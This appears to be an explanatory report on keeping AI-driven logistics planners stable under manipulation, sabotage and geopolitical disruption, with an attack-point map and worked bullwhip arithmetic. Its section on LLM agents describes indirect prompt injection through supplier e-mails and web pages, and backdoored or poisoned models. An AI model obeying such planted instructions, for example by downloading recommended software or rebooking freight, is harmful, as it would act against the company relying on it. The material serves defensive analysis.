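# Keeping AI-driven logistics and planning systems stable under manipulation, sabotage and geopolitical disruption

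## What AI planning systems do and what counts as an attack on them

Retailers, manufacturers and freight companies rely on software to work out how much stock to hold, what to buy, which lorry goes where and who works when. A planning system is any software that makes or proposes these decisions. The discipline behind it, operations research, grew out of military planning in the Second World War. More recently, machine learning has taken over much of the work, and some systems now act before a person has looked at the result. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi et al., 2025) describes this as a move from advice to action. Such systems act on false data as quickly as on accurate data, and a company that depends on one may have no other way to work when it stops.

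### The planning loop

A promotional page from Walmart (2025) gives a fair picture of the usual order of events in a supply chain. At 3:57 a.m., at a fresh-food distribution centre in Coyol, Costa Rica, software is already matching orders to store demand and choosing delivery routes, so the first employees arrive to a finished plan for the day. This example covers most of what planning systems do. They forecast what customers will buy, order goods from the warehouse for each store, route the lorries and schedule the people who load them. The remaining task is to replace the goods that have left the warehouse by buying more from growers and manufacturers, and the new stock may take days or weeks to arrive.

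About an hour later, in Mexico City, Walmart's Self-Healing Inventory program looks for products that have piled up and diverts supply to the stores that need it most. If a store then receives less than expected, staff can ask an AI tool which items fell short.

In a planning loop, reports come in, the software makes a plan, people and machines carry it out, and the results become the next reports. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a planning assistant for the Chinese retailer JD.com. Their paper, *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning*, divides the loop into collecting data, drawing up the plan, executing it, diagnosing where reality has departed from the plan, and correcting it.

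Because the loop is closed, a planner's own decisions affect the data it receives later. A shop that sold out of umbrellas at noon records no umbrella sales that afternoon, however many customers wanted one. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) explains that Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, has to estimate this missing demand from when the stock ran out. Retraining adds a slower loop to the daily one. Alibaba aims to retrain its ordering model every month and a half on the latest 90 days of data, so a false record can distort today's order and, weeks later, the model that places all the other orders.

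### Three kinds of planner

Mathematical optimisation is the oldest of the three. A forecasting model estimates demand, and an analyst writes down a goal (such as lowest cost) and the limits that any plan must respect (such as warehouse space). A program called a solver then computes the best plan within those limits. Every plan the solver returns respects the limits, but they do not protect against bad inputs. If the stock count is false, the solver computes the best plan for the false count rather than for the actual stock. Qi and colleagues add that the data often arrive late or incomplete and that a new constraint can mean planning again from scratch, though they make these points while presenting an alternative.

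A learned policy is a decision rule that a computer has worked out by trial and error, usually through reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries many decisions in a simulation, receives a score for the results, and shifts towards the decisions that scored well. Alibaba's simulation replays past demand, and the score combines how often a product runs out with how long stock sits unsold. The trained neural network then uses a product's supplier, delivery time, coming promotions and shipments on the way to set the order.

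Xie and colleagues found that such training works better if the network only has to choose a target for total stock, with a classical formula doing the rest:

order = target − stock on hand − stock on the way (or zero, if that is negative)

The formula discourages large orders when plenty is already coming, but it is not a safety limit, because the network still sets the target. Xie and colleagues point out that the network could in principle learn to undo the formula altogether.

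An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, chooses and carries out actions. In the JD.com system, an employee might ask for the computer department's November sales plan. The agent looks up the department's standard procedure and turns it into a list of tasks, then writes a database query for two years of sales and the code to analyse them. It revises the list after each result. The published example ends with a sales target of about 120 million renminbi and a recommendation to raise the holiday promotion budget by 150%. Written instructions steer much of this process, so a misleading document could do as much harm as a misleading number. Dai and colleagues stress that an instruction in a prompt does not bind the model the way a constraint binds a solver.

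In practice, planning systems mix these approaches. The JD.com agent can call forecasting functions that the company already trusts, and Dai and colleagues describe early deployments in which a language model only translates a planner's request into a problem for a conventional solver.

### What companies run in 2026

Companies have used learned ordering for some years. *Deep Inventory Management* (2022) reported a trial in one of the world's largest supply chains that cut inventory by about 12% with no significant change in revenue. Alibaba has gone furthest in the published record. Since October 2025, its learned policy has managed replenishment for everything it sells directly on its Tmall site, more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. Xie and colleagues compared the April 2025 rollout with a simulation of the old system and found that imported goods sat in stock for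 one day less and domestic goods for two days less, with no distinguishable change in how often products ran out.

The American freight company C.H. Robinson (2026) makes some of the largest claims about LLM agents. It says that hundreds of connected agents now work across its operations, that they quote a price in 32 seconds and process an order in 90, and that it has automated appointments at 42,000 locations. Elsewhere it says the agents perform millions of shipping tasks autonomously. All of these figures are the company's own. Slides from May 2026 (C.H. Robinson, 2026) show an agent that checks with a carrier whether it collected a shipment and works out the next step, with exceptions still going to a member of staff.

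Many other systems only recommend actions. CargoPilot, one of more than 25 agents and applications in Microsoft's *Supply Chain 2.0*, compares routes, costs and carbon emissions and recommends a shipment. The JD.com assistant drafts plans and suggests corrections for business staff. Qi and colleagues report that it cut weekly analysis time by about 40% and raised the share of stock requests filled by 2–3%, measured against the previous level, so other changes at the company may account for part of the gain. Walmart uses both kinds of system. Its Self-Healing Inventory redirects goods automatically, while its question-answering tools recommend next steps to employees. In a later account, Walmart says that many of its assistants are moving towards greater autonomy.

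It is worth checking whether a company's system only proposes purchases or makes them itself. Foley & Lardner's *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, a law firm's guide for manufacturers, credits Walmart with autonomous replenishment. Walmart's own accounts describe moving stock and deciding where to keep it, but don't mention agents that buy from suppliers on their own. The difference matters for security because a system that buys on its own can turn a false report into a bad purchase without a person approving it.

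### Manipulation, sabotage and geopolitical disruption

Manipulation means deliberately feeding a working system false or misleading information so that it makes bad decisions. For example, a rival places thousands of orders that it intends to cancel, and the planner buys stock to fill them. Foley & Lardner describe an accidental case in which an agent misreads duplicated demand data and orders too much. Someone could cause the same error by inserting the duplicates on purpose. In both cases the software runs as designed, without crashing.

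Sabotage is easier to notice. It means deliberately disabling or damaging the software, data or equipment a plan depends on. For example, an intruder might lock a warehouse database on the morning of a sale so that the lorries cannot load. MIT CTL's *Supply chains under (cyber) attack* (2025) argues that, for this reason, companies should treat cybersecurity as a core supply chain function and build in redundancy.

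Geopolitical disruption is the loss of a route, supplier, computing service or AI model through war, sanctions or a government's decision. It can make a plan impossible to carry out even when the data is accurate and the software works. Kaysun, a Wisconsin maker of moulded plastic parts, faced this risk when tension rose around the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for plastic resins. According to *AI transforms procurement from back office task to strategic front line* in Insight on Business, Kaysun's purchasing director used AI tools to assess alternative suppliers in six hours, a job that might once have taken two weeks.

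A strait can close without anyone intending to harm Kaysun, but manipulation and sabotage are deliberate. Companies normally size their reserves by how often things have gone wrong before, and that method is unreliable against an opponent who chooses when to strike. Suppose two suppliers each fail independently on one day in a hundred. Both will fail together on one day in ten thousand, or about once in 27 years, and a company might reasonably accept that risk. An opponent who can disable both suppliers will do so on the same day, and will choose a damaging time, such as the day before a big promotion.

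How reassuring good results are also depends on when they were measured. Xie and colleagues argue that Alibaba's system stays stable when the company retrains it, using figures from July and August 2025. They chose those months because Tmall has no major promotions then. That is sensible for comparing one year with another, but it leaves out the Singles' Day sales in November, which an attacker would wait for.

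If a planner always sends lorries down the road with the fewest past incidents, opponents can also learn to ambush that road. *Contested Route Planning* (2025) therefore models routing as a game between two players, Blue and Red, and warns that routes planned without regard to the opponent's reactions risk being highly exploitable. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) points out that an adversary can search for inputs that testers left out, such as false sensor readings or biased training data. Good test results on ordinary and unusual cases are therefore weak evidence that a system is safe under attack.

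### Why accuracy is not stability

Companies tend to report accuracy. Amazon says its forecasting model, which covers hundreds of millions of products a day, improved regional forecasts for millions of popular items by 20%. But a planner can be accurate without being stable. In a stable system, orders, stocks and schedules stay within set limits after a disturbance and return to normal.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. A shop sells 100 units a day, and deliveries take three days. Planner A orders enough to bring its total to 500 units, counting both what is in the shop and what is on the way. Planner B orders enough to bring its total to 300 units, counting only what is in the shop. On a normal day the shop opens with 200 units and both planners order 100, so their orders look the same. On day 0, customers buy 150 units, and from day 1 demand returns to 100 a day.

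| Day | A: opening stock | A: order | B: opening stock | B: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 4 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 6 | 200 | 100 | 300 | 0 |
| 10 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 250 |
| 15 | 200 | 100 | 500 | 0 |
| 20 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 300 |

Planner A replaces the 50 extra units once and is back to normal by day 4. Planner B also looks normal on day 4, but it has already ordered the same missing units three times. It overshoots, stops ordering, runs short and over-orders again, and by day 20 the shop opens with no stock. A forecast of 100 units was right on every day but one. The problem comes from combining a delay with a rule that ignores it. Dai and colleagues argue more generally that decisions which look sensible locally can add up to an unstable supply chain. If the supplier plans from B's orders, the swings can grow again at the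 next stage, which is known as the bullwhip effect.

An attacker can also make a good planner over-order. If someone blanks out planner A's report of goods on the way, the planner counts 200 units instead of 400 and orders 300 a day. It buys 900 units in the three days before the first of those deliveries arrives, although the shop needed only 300.

### Three ways to limit the damage

Bounded autonomy means letting a system act alone only within fixed limits on amount, speed, type of action and reversibility. A cap of 150 units on each day's order would have limited planner A's surplus from the blanked report to 150 units over those three days instead of 600, and given somebody time to notice. Foley & Lardner recommend requiring a person's approval beyond set thresholds for value, volume and changes of route. Some products already offer such limits. UA.News' *Amazon launches AI agents for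 business software procurement* relays a Fortune report of agents that buy on their own only within the categories and rules their company has set.

A fallback mode is a simpler way of operating, automatic or manual, for when the main planner is unavailable or distrusted. Dai and colleagues insist that engineers design it in advance, because staff who improvise during a failure will do worse. In their inventory example, a warning sign such as unusually volatile orders switches the system to a conservative rule like planner A's, and if the trouble persists, a person must authorise each commitment. The switch helps only if the simple rule receives reliable data, since planner A also used a simple rule and one missing report was enough to cause an error.

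Optionality is the ability to change supplier, route, capacity or provider later, and a company pays for it in advance. Kaysun's impressive six-hour search took place during a crisis, and its purchasing director expected other manufacturers to be looking for alternative suppliers too. At that point, a contract that already reserves some of a supplier's output is worth much more than a list of suppliers.

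## Mapping the points where an adversary can act

Limits, fallback modes and reserved contracts all cost money, so a company first has to find out where an opponent could interfere with its planning. Mapping the planning loop is a practical way to do that.

### The procedure

An analyst can map the points where an adversary can act by first drawing the planning loop for one site, with an arrow for everything that enters it, including sales records, delivery notices, e-mails, software updates and lorries. Next to each arrow, the analyst lists everyone who can add, change or hold back what passes along it, then notes what an opponent would gain by interfering there. The last step is to rank the points by how much damage interference would do and how easily an opponent could reach them.

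Several parties may be able to change a report that a company might think of as its own record. In the earlier example, planner A bought 600 units too many when its report of goods on the way went blank. The supplier sends the dispatch notice for that report, the carrier updates it, a clerk can correct it, and the firm that maintains the software can do all three. The supplier also has a motive to interfere, because it sells the extra units.

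The ranking uses ease of access instead of past frequency because an opponent chooses where to strike. Past cases still show how seriously to take a threat, so each point also needs a label. "Documented" means someone has attacked a logistics operation at that point. "Research" means experiments or simulations have shown such an attack, and "conjectured" means only reasoning supports it.

### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

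*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a vocabulary for the machine-learning parts of the map. It sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, the attacker's goal, what the attacker controls and how much the attacker knows.

An attack on availability makes a system slow or useless. An attack on integrity makes it produce results that suit the attacker, which covers most manipulation of a planning system. An attack on privacy extracts confidential information, such as a retailer's sales history. For generative AI, including LLM agents, the taxonomy adds misuse, in which someone bypasses the owner's restrictions on the system.

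The attacker's capabilities are the most useful part for a map because they correspond to who can write to each component of the system. The planning examples below are illustrations.

| What the attacker controls | What that allows | Example in a planning system |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Adding or changing records that a model learns from | False orders that shape the next retraining |
| Input data | Changing what a finished model receives | A phone that reports the wrong location |
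| Resources | Changing documents that a generative model takes in | A misleading supplier e-mail |
| The model | Changing its internal settings | A hidden fault in a forecasting model bought from outside |
| Source code | Changing the learning program or its libraries | A corrupted software update |
| Queries | Sending inputs and seeing the results | A supplier that varies its reported stock and watches the orders |

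Query access is easy to overlook. A supplier that reports its stock every week and then receives an order sees both an input to the model and the result. Over a year, it could work out how its reports affect its orders without knowing anything about the model. Vassilev and colleagues consider attacks that require so little knowledge to be the most practical.

They leave ordinary cyberattacks on the computers that run the AI to traditional cybersecurity. A logistics map has to include those computers, the equipment in the building, and the company's suppliers, carriers and customers.

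### Reports from the world

Bloomberg's *Amazon Drivers Are Hanging Smartphones in Trees to Get More Work* (2020) describes phones hung outside Amazon delivery stations and Whole Foods shops near Chicago by drivers for Amazon Flex, an app that offers delivery work to people who use their own cars. For urgent deliveries, an automated system used drivers' phones to detect who was nearby and sent them an offer, which they had a few minutes to accept. The system could locate a phone to within about 20 feet, so a phone hanging by the shop door received the offer before a driver parked a block away. Drivers in on the scheme synced their own phones with the one in the tree and waited for offers.

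Other drivers suspected that a middleman was charging for the service. Chetan Sharma, a wireless industry consultant, thought the organisers probably used several phones to spread the work across many accounts, making the scheme harder for Amazon to detect. One of Bloomberg's sources said that some account holders accepted routes at $18 an hour and paid someone else $10 an hour to drive them, which let people without a valid licence or permission to work get round Amazon's checks. A false location could therefore also result in an unapproved driver carrying the goods.

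An Amazon spokesperson told Business Insider that the story described the system inaccurately and that the tactic was not very effective, according to Oddity Central. Inverse's *Amazon wasted no time in squashing delivery drivers' hack* cites a later Bloomberg report that drivers who had used the trick were getting less work, while people further away were getting more. If so, proximity probably did matter until Amazon changed the rule. False reports to a dispatch system are a documented tactic, though there is some doubt about how well this one worked.

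Amazon's drivers already had permission to report their locations, so nobody needed to break into the company's computers. Ships that broadcast false positions exploit the same trust in self-reported locations.

An opponent can also deceive people, so that accurate sensors report behaviour the opponent has caused. Waniek, Raman and colleagues (2021), in *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks*, studied false traffic information that draws drivers towards a place or persuades them to avoid it, creating congestion across a city. They proved that finding the most damaging set of streets to target is computationally intractable, so no practical method can guarantee the best answer for a large city. An attacker would have to use rules of thumb, but these may still cause serious jams.

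The 2020 preprint *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks* used surveys to learn whether people would follow and forward false alerts, then simulated the effect on traffic. It is research evidence rather than a record of a real attack, since no real drivers were diverted. In such an attack, the traffic jam would be real, so a route planner would receive accurate speed readings and a check for false data would find nothing wrong.

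An adversary could manipulate demand in the same way. *Protecting infrastructure performance from disinformation attacks* considers an adversary who spreads false information to change how much people consume. A false rumour of a shortage could fill the shops with customers, and the planner would then receive accurate figures for sales driven by the rumour. This is conjecture as an attack on a stock planner, but it belongs on the map because the company cannot control who starts a rumour.

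### Training data and the model

Poisoning means corrupting a model or the data it learns from. Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoning is difficult in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. They list three documented cases: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware-checking service VirusTotal. In each case, the owner kept updating the system with outside material, some of which the attackers supplied.

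None of the three cases involves logistics. Researchers have poisoned models that use tables of business data, which are closer to a stock planner, but a similar attack on an ordering model is still conjecture. Alibaba's ordering model has a slower version of the same weakness, because the company plans to keep retraining it on recent records. Anyone who can place an order can add to those records, but the false orders would have to outweigh a large number of genuine ones to shift the model.

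Companies that buy a model should also list its supplier among the parties that can change the system. Someone who tampers with a model before delivery could make it behave normally in tests and fail when a particular pattern appears in its input. Vassilev and colleagues call protection against such tampering a critical open problem. The map should record where a model came from, who can update it and which outside data it learns from.

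### Instructions and documents read by an LLM agent

When a carrier e-mails an LLM agent about a late lorry, the agent's model receives both the message and the company's own instructions as text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many security problems to language models' lack of separate channels for data and instructions. This lets an attacker place an instruction where the company expects only information, an attack known as indirect prompt injection.

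*SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on LLM agents, assumes an adversary with no access to the model, the company's instructions or the computers that run them. This adversary can only leave misleading material where the agent is likely to find it. In the survey's running example, an agent that books business travel searches for a hotel, finds a blog promising a corporate discount through an outside service, and downloads the software the blog recommends. In freight, the misleading material could be a carrier's rate sheet or a supplier's delivery notice.

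How long the damage lasts depends on where the material ends up. A misleading page that an agent reads during one task will usually affect only that task, but if the agent saves the content to its memory or a shared document store, it can affect later decisions. Yang and colleagues also warn that an agent's own output can return as input. A planning agent that writes a false delivery date into a shared file may read it the next morning as fact.

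Anyone who can e-mail the agent, edit a web page it consults or offer it a software tool can supply input at this point. The label here is "research" because Yang and colleagues draw mainly on experiments. Access is very easy, though, and the possible damage grows when a company gives an agent authority to book lorries or buy goods.

### Software and hosting

*Identifying the Key Vulnerabilities in the Warehouses of the Future* (Rodríguez García, Betts and Ponce, 2025) provides a useful checklist of weak points in warehouses. It links 26 vulnerabilities to five kinds of disruption: cyberattacks, technology sabotage, technology failures, power and network outages, and accidents between people and machines. The MIT researchers held 30 interviews and three focus groups with more than 40 specialists, visited five warehouses and reviewed 207 articles.

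The researchers connected a vulnerability to a disruption when interviewees mentioned the two together or when the technical link was obvious. Their results show where specialists expect trouble but don't measure how often it happens. The list is also incomplete. A journal review of automated warehouses, mentioned on the web page of MIT CTL's *Supply Chain Cybersecurity Lab*, counts 48 vulnerabilities.

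Outside access was a recurring concern. Companies that supply warehouse software and robots often want a permanent remote connection for maintenance, and some ask for direct access to the live stock database. A former engineer at a robot maker said the worst case would be an attack on the maker that then reaches its customers through the maintenance connection. A security executive at a logistics company said attackers are most likely to target a system one step away from the one they want, because more people watch the main system. MIT CTL makes a similar point about attacks that begin at a shared provider and spread, as ransomware at the software company Blue Yonder did in 2024.

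Attacks on this point are well documented. In October 2023, intruders compromised servers at Ace Hardware, an American retail cooperative. The servers ran its warehouse management system, the software that tracks stock and directs work inside a warehouse. For weeks, the distribution centres could not fill online orders or restock shops. Rodríguez García and colleagues also describe how attackers might flood an order system with fake orders until it collapses. A much smaller number of fake orders would leave the software running but distort its demand data, so attackers could use the same access for sabotage or manipulation.

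Hundreds of companies manage freight with Bluvoyix, a shipping platform made by Bluspark Global. According to Fox News, the security researcher Eaton Zveare found that outsiders could retrieve customers' passwords without logging in and could create administrator accounts with access to shipment records going back to 2007. Zveare spent weeks trying to reach the company, which replied through its lawyers only after he had gone to the press. Bluspark has since fixed five flaws, and no attack through them is documented. The company says it has no indication of any effect on customers, but has not said whether it found evidence that anyone manipulated shipments.

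A government can belong on this list too. If it can order a cloud company to stop serving a customer, it can hold back everything that passes through that company's computers.

### Equipment and counterparties

Plans for chilled food depend on working refrigeration, which an adversary can attack. In May 2026, attackers broke into a food production plant in Israel and took over its freezer controllers. According to NPR's *A new cold war*, they changed the safety limits, switched off the alerts and ran the compressors until they broke. They also installed data-erasing code on office computers. The plant stopped for more than a week while engineers waited for parts from abroad. Omri Segev Moyal, whose firm handled the response, is confident that an Iranian military group was responsible.

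Similar attacks followed in France on 11 and 12 October, when supermarkets including about 150 Intermarché shops and 80 belonging to Coopérative U lost control of their refrigeration. Mathur reports in *From supermarkets to airports* that temperatures reached 50 degrees Celsius in places, spoiling food and starting fires. Intermarché's chief executive estimated that the industry lost tens of millions of euros in a single day. In early November, attackers hit food stores in at least six more European countries.

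Nobody has publicly identified who carried out the European attacks. In August, the security firm Claroty had reported flaws in a controller made by the Danish company Danfoss, but Mathur notes that investigators had not established whether the attackers used those flaws. NPR later reported that French officials had named Danfoss equipment as one of the ways the attackers got in. Refrigeration also failed at shops on US military bases in August. Former officials told NPR that investigators are treating these failures as a cyberattack, but the Pentagon has not confirmed it.

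An attack that spoils stored food and turns off the alerts can lead to a bad plan without touching the planning system. Stock records usually count cases, so spoiled food appears as available until someone writes it off. Without alerts, that may not happen until morning, after the software has already assigned the food to shops.

Counterparties can cause a loss without damaging anything. Jalopnik's *Cargo Freight Thieves Are Embracing AI To Target An Already-Struggling Supply Chain* describes criminals who use stolen or invented identities to pose as legitimate carriers, collect the freight and drive away. AI tools help them fake documents, e-mails and voices. A plan can fail this way even if the planning system chose a sensible carrier at a fair price, because an impostor collects the freight instead. Jalopnik puts American losses from all cargo theft at hundreds of millions of dollars a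 year but gives no figure for impersonation, so the scale of this attack is unclear.

An opponent can also physically enter a warehouse. The security executive interviewed by Rodríguez García and colleagues called physical access the biggest risk to a warehouse because it lets an intruder do the most damage with the least effort. The map should also include equipment makers. Most suppliers of mobile warehouse robots acknowledge that their machines come from China, so a political dispute could interrupt the supply of spare parts or updates.

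### Whether attacks on models deserve much attention

There is a strong case that ordinary intrusion matters far more than attacks on models. The costly incidents above involved servers, passwords and industrial controllers. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shut down its systems after a cyberattack in September 2025, and production did not return to normal until mid-November. According to Mathur, the Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated the cost to the British economy at £1.9 billion and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations. An attack on the medical technology company Stryker in March 2026 disrupted its orders, manufacturing and shipments. Nothing in Mathur's account of either incident suggests that the attackers tampered with an AI model.

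Attackers who do face an AI model also tend to use simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial system that detects fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 pages that the system had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 designed to deceive it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the mathematical techniques common in the research literature. A company with a limited budget should fix an exposed password before defending against those techniques.

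The term "attacks on models" covers two different things. Corrupting a model's training is difficult and has no documented case in logistics. Giving a finished system a false report or a misleading document can take little effort, and better passwords will not stop it, because the sender has permission to send it. The drivers who put phones in trees did not need to break into a system, and neither does the adversary in Yang and colleagues' survey.

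Incident counts may also understate manipulation. Warehouse staff who cannot ship know within minutes that something is wrong, but staff who have bought too much of a product may blame the forecast. This is a reason to look for manipulation, not evidence that it is common. The two threats can also combine, as when an intruder gets into the stock database, edits a few counts and leaves the system running.

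On this evidence, the largest share of the security budget should go to defending against intrusion. False reports and documents should come next, ahead of poisoned training data, and they matter more with each decision that a company lets software make alone.

### A map for one distribution centre

A hypothetical grocery distribution centre ships 50,000 cases a day to 60 shops, including 20,000 chilled cases. It keeps three days of chilled stock, or 60,000 cases. A full lorry carries 1,500 cases. A learned model orders the stock, and an LLM agent books carriers and reschedules deliveries by e-mail.

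The consequence is high if an attack could destroy or delay more than a day's shipments. It is medium if the loss lies between one lorryload and a day's shipments, and low if it is smaller. Access is easy if an outsider can interfere without breaking in. It is moderate if the attacker needs a stolen login, an exposed device or the unwitting help of many people, and hard if the attack takes months of effort. The ranking compares consequence first, then access, then the strength of the evidence.

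| Rank | Point | Who can write to it | What an opponent gains | Evidence | Consequence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warehouse management system | Staff, software company, hosting provider | Stops all shipping | Documented | High | Moderate |
| 2 | Refrigeration controllers | Staff, maintenance contractor, anyone online if exposed | Destroys chilled stock | Documented | High | Moderate |
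| 3 | Carrier booking and collection | Carriers and anyone posing as one | Steals a load | Documented | Medium | Easy |
| 4 | Documents the agent reads | Suppliers, carriers, anyone with its e-mail address | Moves deliveries or diverts bookings | Research | Medium | Easy |
| 5 | Customer and shop orders | Customers, shop staff | Creates a surplus or a shortage | Conjectured | Medium | Easy |
| 6 | Training records | Customers and suppliers, over months | Skews later orders | Conjectured | Medium | Hard |
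| 7 | Driver locations | Drivers | Wins extra work | Documented | Low | Easy |
| 8 | Traffic conditions | Anyone who can spread a rumour | Delays lorries | Research | Low | Moderate |

The warehouse management system and the refrigeration controllers have the same ratings. The warehouse system comes first because a week's outage would delay 350,000 cases, while a refrigeration failure would destroy 60,000 cases and would not affect the dry goods. Driver locations rank low even though the evidence is good, because a driver who fakes a location to win a job will usually still deliver the goods.

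Next, the company should look for names that appear more than once. If the same contractor maintains the refrigerators and the warehouse software, an attacker with one stolen login can reach the two most damaging points on the map. The company should also redraw the map whenever the business changes. One firm told Rodríguez García and colleagues that cyberattacks on it rose by 200% during mergers and acquisitions, when it was connecting unfamiliar systems and staff.

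Changing what the software is allowed to do can alter the ranking just as much. The agent's documents rank fourth because the agent can only book carriers and move deliveries. If the company also let it buy stock without a limit, one misleading e-mail could make it order more than 50,000 unwanted cases. The documents would then rank first, because the consequence would be high and access would still be easy.

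## Estimating how far a false report spreads

If a warehouse that sells 100 units a day also reports 20 false sales a day, the damage depends on how the planner turns sales figures into orders and how many companies further up the supply chain treat those orders as evidence of demand. An analyst can estimate both effects with simple arithmetic before building a simulation.

### The order-up-to rule

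Planner A, in the earlier shop example, followed an order-up-to rule: each evening it ordered enough to bring its total stock, on hand and on the way, up to a fixed target. More often the target moves with the forecast:

target = L × forecast

L is the number of days of demand the stock must cover, and the forecast is the average demand over the last p days. Companies often set L a little longer than the delivery time and treat the excess as safety stock. In the example below, deliveries take three days and the warehouse stocks enough for four, so L is 4. Its forecast averages the last five days of demand, so p is 5.

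Yesterday's order brought the total up to yesterday's target. Tonight's order has to replace what customers bought today and add any change in the target:

order = today's demand + (today's target − yesterday's target)

When the average moves forward by a day, today's demand enters it and the demand of five days ago drops out. The forecast changes by the difference between the two divided by p, and the target changes by L times as much. Putting this into the order gives:

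order = (1 + L/p) × today's demand − (L/p) × demand that dropped out

For this warehouse, the order is 1.8 times today's demand minus 0.8 times the demand of five days ago. At a steady 100 units a day, that is 180 − 80 = 100. If customers buy one extra unit, the planner replaces it and adds 0.8 of a unit in case demand is rising. This is a reasonable response to a real sale, but if the sale is invented, the planner orders one unit to replace stock that never left and 0.8 of a unit for growth that isn't happening.

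### The bullwhip effect and its formula

Executives at Procter & Gamble noticed that parents bought Pampers nappies at a fairly constant rate, while retailers' orders varied a good deal and wholesalers' orders varied even more. They coined the term "bullwhip effect" for order swings that grow at each stage upstream. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (Chen, Drezner and colleagues, 2000) calculates how much of this growth comes from forecasting and delivery times alone.

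They measured swings by variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If demand on one day is independent of demand on another, the variance of the warehouse's orders is 1.8² + 0.8² = 3.88 times the variance of demand. The general formula, which the same researchers derive in a book chapter, *The Bullwhip Effect* by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, is:

variance of orders ÷ variance of demand ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

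The two sides are equal if the target is simply L times the forecast, as it is here. A planner that also adjusts its safety stock to recent volatility can produce larger swings, so the formula gives a minimum. Real ratios can be higher than 3.88. Petropoulos, Akkermans and colleagues (2025) report in *Operations & Supply Chain Management* that production orders for a British dairy product had 7.68 times the variance of the retailer's demand.

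Orders vary less when the forecast averages demand over more days. With p at 20, the ratio falls to 1.48, but the planner takes longer to notice a real change in demand. Exponential smoothing, which gives recent days more weight than older ones, raises the ratio to 5.8 when tuned to be as accurate as the five-day average. A fixed target eliminates the bullwhip effect, but Chen and colleagues do not recommend giving up forecasts, because a company would then have to guess its demand.

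The variance ratio describes random daily noise. A false report can skew the data in the same direction for days, so the order formula is better for estimating its effect.

### Five days of false sales

Suppose true demand is 100 units a day and an intruder adds 20 false sales to each day's records for five days. The planner reads demand as 120 and orders 1.8 × 120 − 0.8 × 100 = 136 units each day. By day five it has ordered 680 units to replace the 500 sold, so the warehouse has 180 units too many, counting goods on the way.

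That surplus has two causes. The forecast has risen by 20, which adds 80 units to the target. The records also show 100 units as sold that are still on the shelf. Once the false sales stop, the forecast comes back down and the planner orders 84 a day for five days, which removes the 80. The other 100 units stay until somebody counts the stock and corrects the records.

If the false figures had reached only the forecasting data and the stock record had stayed accurate, the planner would have ordered 116 a day. The surplus would have peaked at 80 units and disappeared by day ten. Anyone mapping attack points should therefore find out which records a false sale changes.

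The warehouse buys from a manufacturer, which buys its boxes from a packaging maker. If both suppliers use the warehouse's rule and settings and see each order on the day it is placed, each stage multiplies the error by 1.8 while the false report lasts. An error of 20 units therefore grows to 36 in the warehouse's orders, 65 in the manufacturer's and 117 in the packaging maker's.

| Days | Reported demand | Warehouse orders | Manufacturer orders | Packaging maker orders |
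|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1–5 | 120 | 136 | 165 | 217 |
| 6–10 | 100 | 84 | 42 | −56 |
| 11–15 | 100 | 100 | 113 | 169 |
| 16–20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

In five days, 100 invented sales lead the packaging maker to buy enough material for 583 more boxes than customers need. Then its orders collapse. The formula gives an order of −56 because Chen and colleagues assume that a company can return excess stock for free. They report that this assumption makes little difference in their simulations, but those used random demand. In this example, a packaging maker that cannot return anything orders nothing from day 6 to day 11, and its suppliers could reasonably conclude that they had lost the customer.

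A longer lie does more damage at the warehouse but becomes less conspicuous. If the intruder adds e false sales a day for d days, and d is at least p, the warehouse's surplus on the last day is:

surplus = e × (L + d)

Twenty false sales a day for 30 days add 20 × 34 = 680 units to the orders. Orders are 136 a day for the first five days and 120 a day after that, which looks like a product that has started to sell better.

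### Understated demand and missing orders

An intruder could instead remove 20 sales a day from the records. The planner then receives a figure of 80 sales and orders 64 units, and by day five the warehouse is 180 units short. The arithmetic is the same as in the first case, with the signs reversed, but the consequences are worse because the warehouse runs out on day six while its records still show 100 units on the shelf.

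The intruder has stopped by then, but the sales figures are still misleading because a warehouse can't sell goods it doesn't have. On days seven and eight, only 64 units arrive each day, so it sells only 64. If the planner treats sales as demand, it orders 51 units on each of those evenings, fewer than it ordered during the false reports. Smaller orders lead to lower sales, which lead to still smaller orders, and on day 17 the warehouse has nothing to sell, although customers still want 100 units a day.

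Somebody would probably notice the empty shelf well before that. A count on the evening of day six would raise that day's order from 102 units to 202. Estimating the demand missed while a product was out of stock, as Alibaba does, would also help, but it would not remove the 100 imaginary units from the records.

Suppose the sabotage is an outage instead, so the demand reports are accurate but no orders go out for five days. Deliveries already on the way keep the warehouse supplied until the end of day four. The first new order leaves on the evening of day six and arrives on the morning of day nine. The warehouse therefore has nothing to sell from day five through day eight, which leaves 400 units of demand unmet.

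| Five-day event | Daily order | Total stock on day 5, against normal | First unmet demand | Error left in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports say 120 | 136 | 180 over | None | 100 units too few |
| Reports say 80 | 64 | 180 under | Day 6 | 100 units too many |
| No orders go out | 0 | 400 under (nothing left) | Day 5 | None |

The outage does more damage at first, but staff know what went wrong and can trust their records when they restart. They still have to be careful with the first order. If the customers from days five and six are still waiting for their goods, and the planner has counted their demand correctly, it orders 600 units on day six. A manufacturer's planner that receives no orders for five days and then one for 600 will itself order nothing for five days and then 680. Staff could prevent this by phoning the manufacturer to explain the outage.

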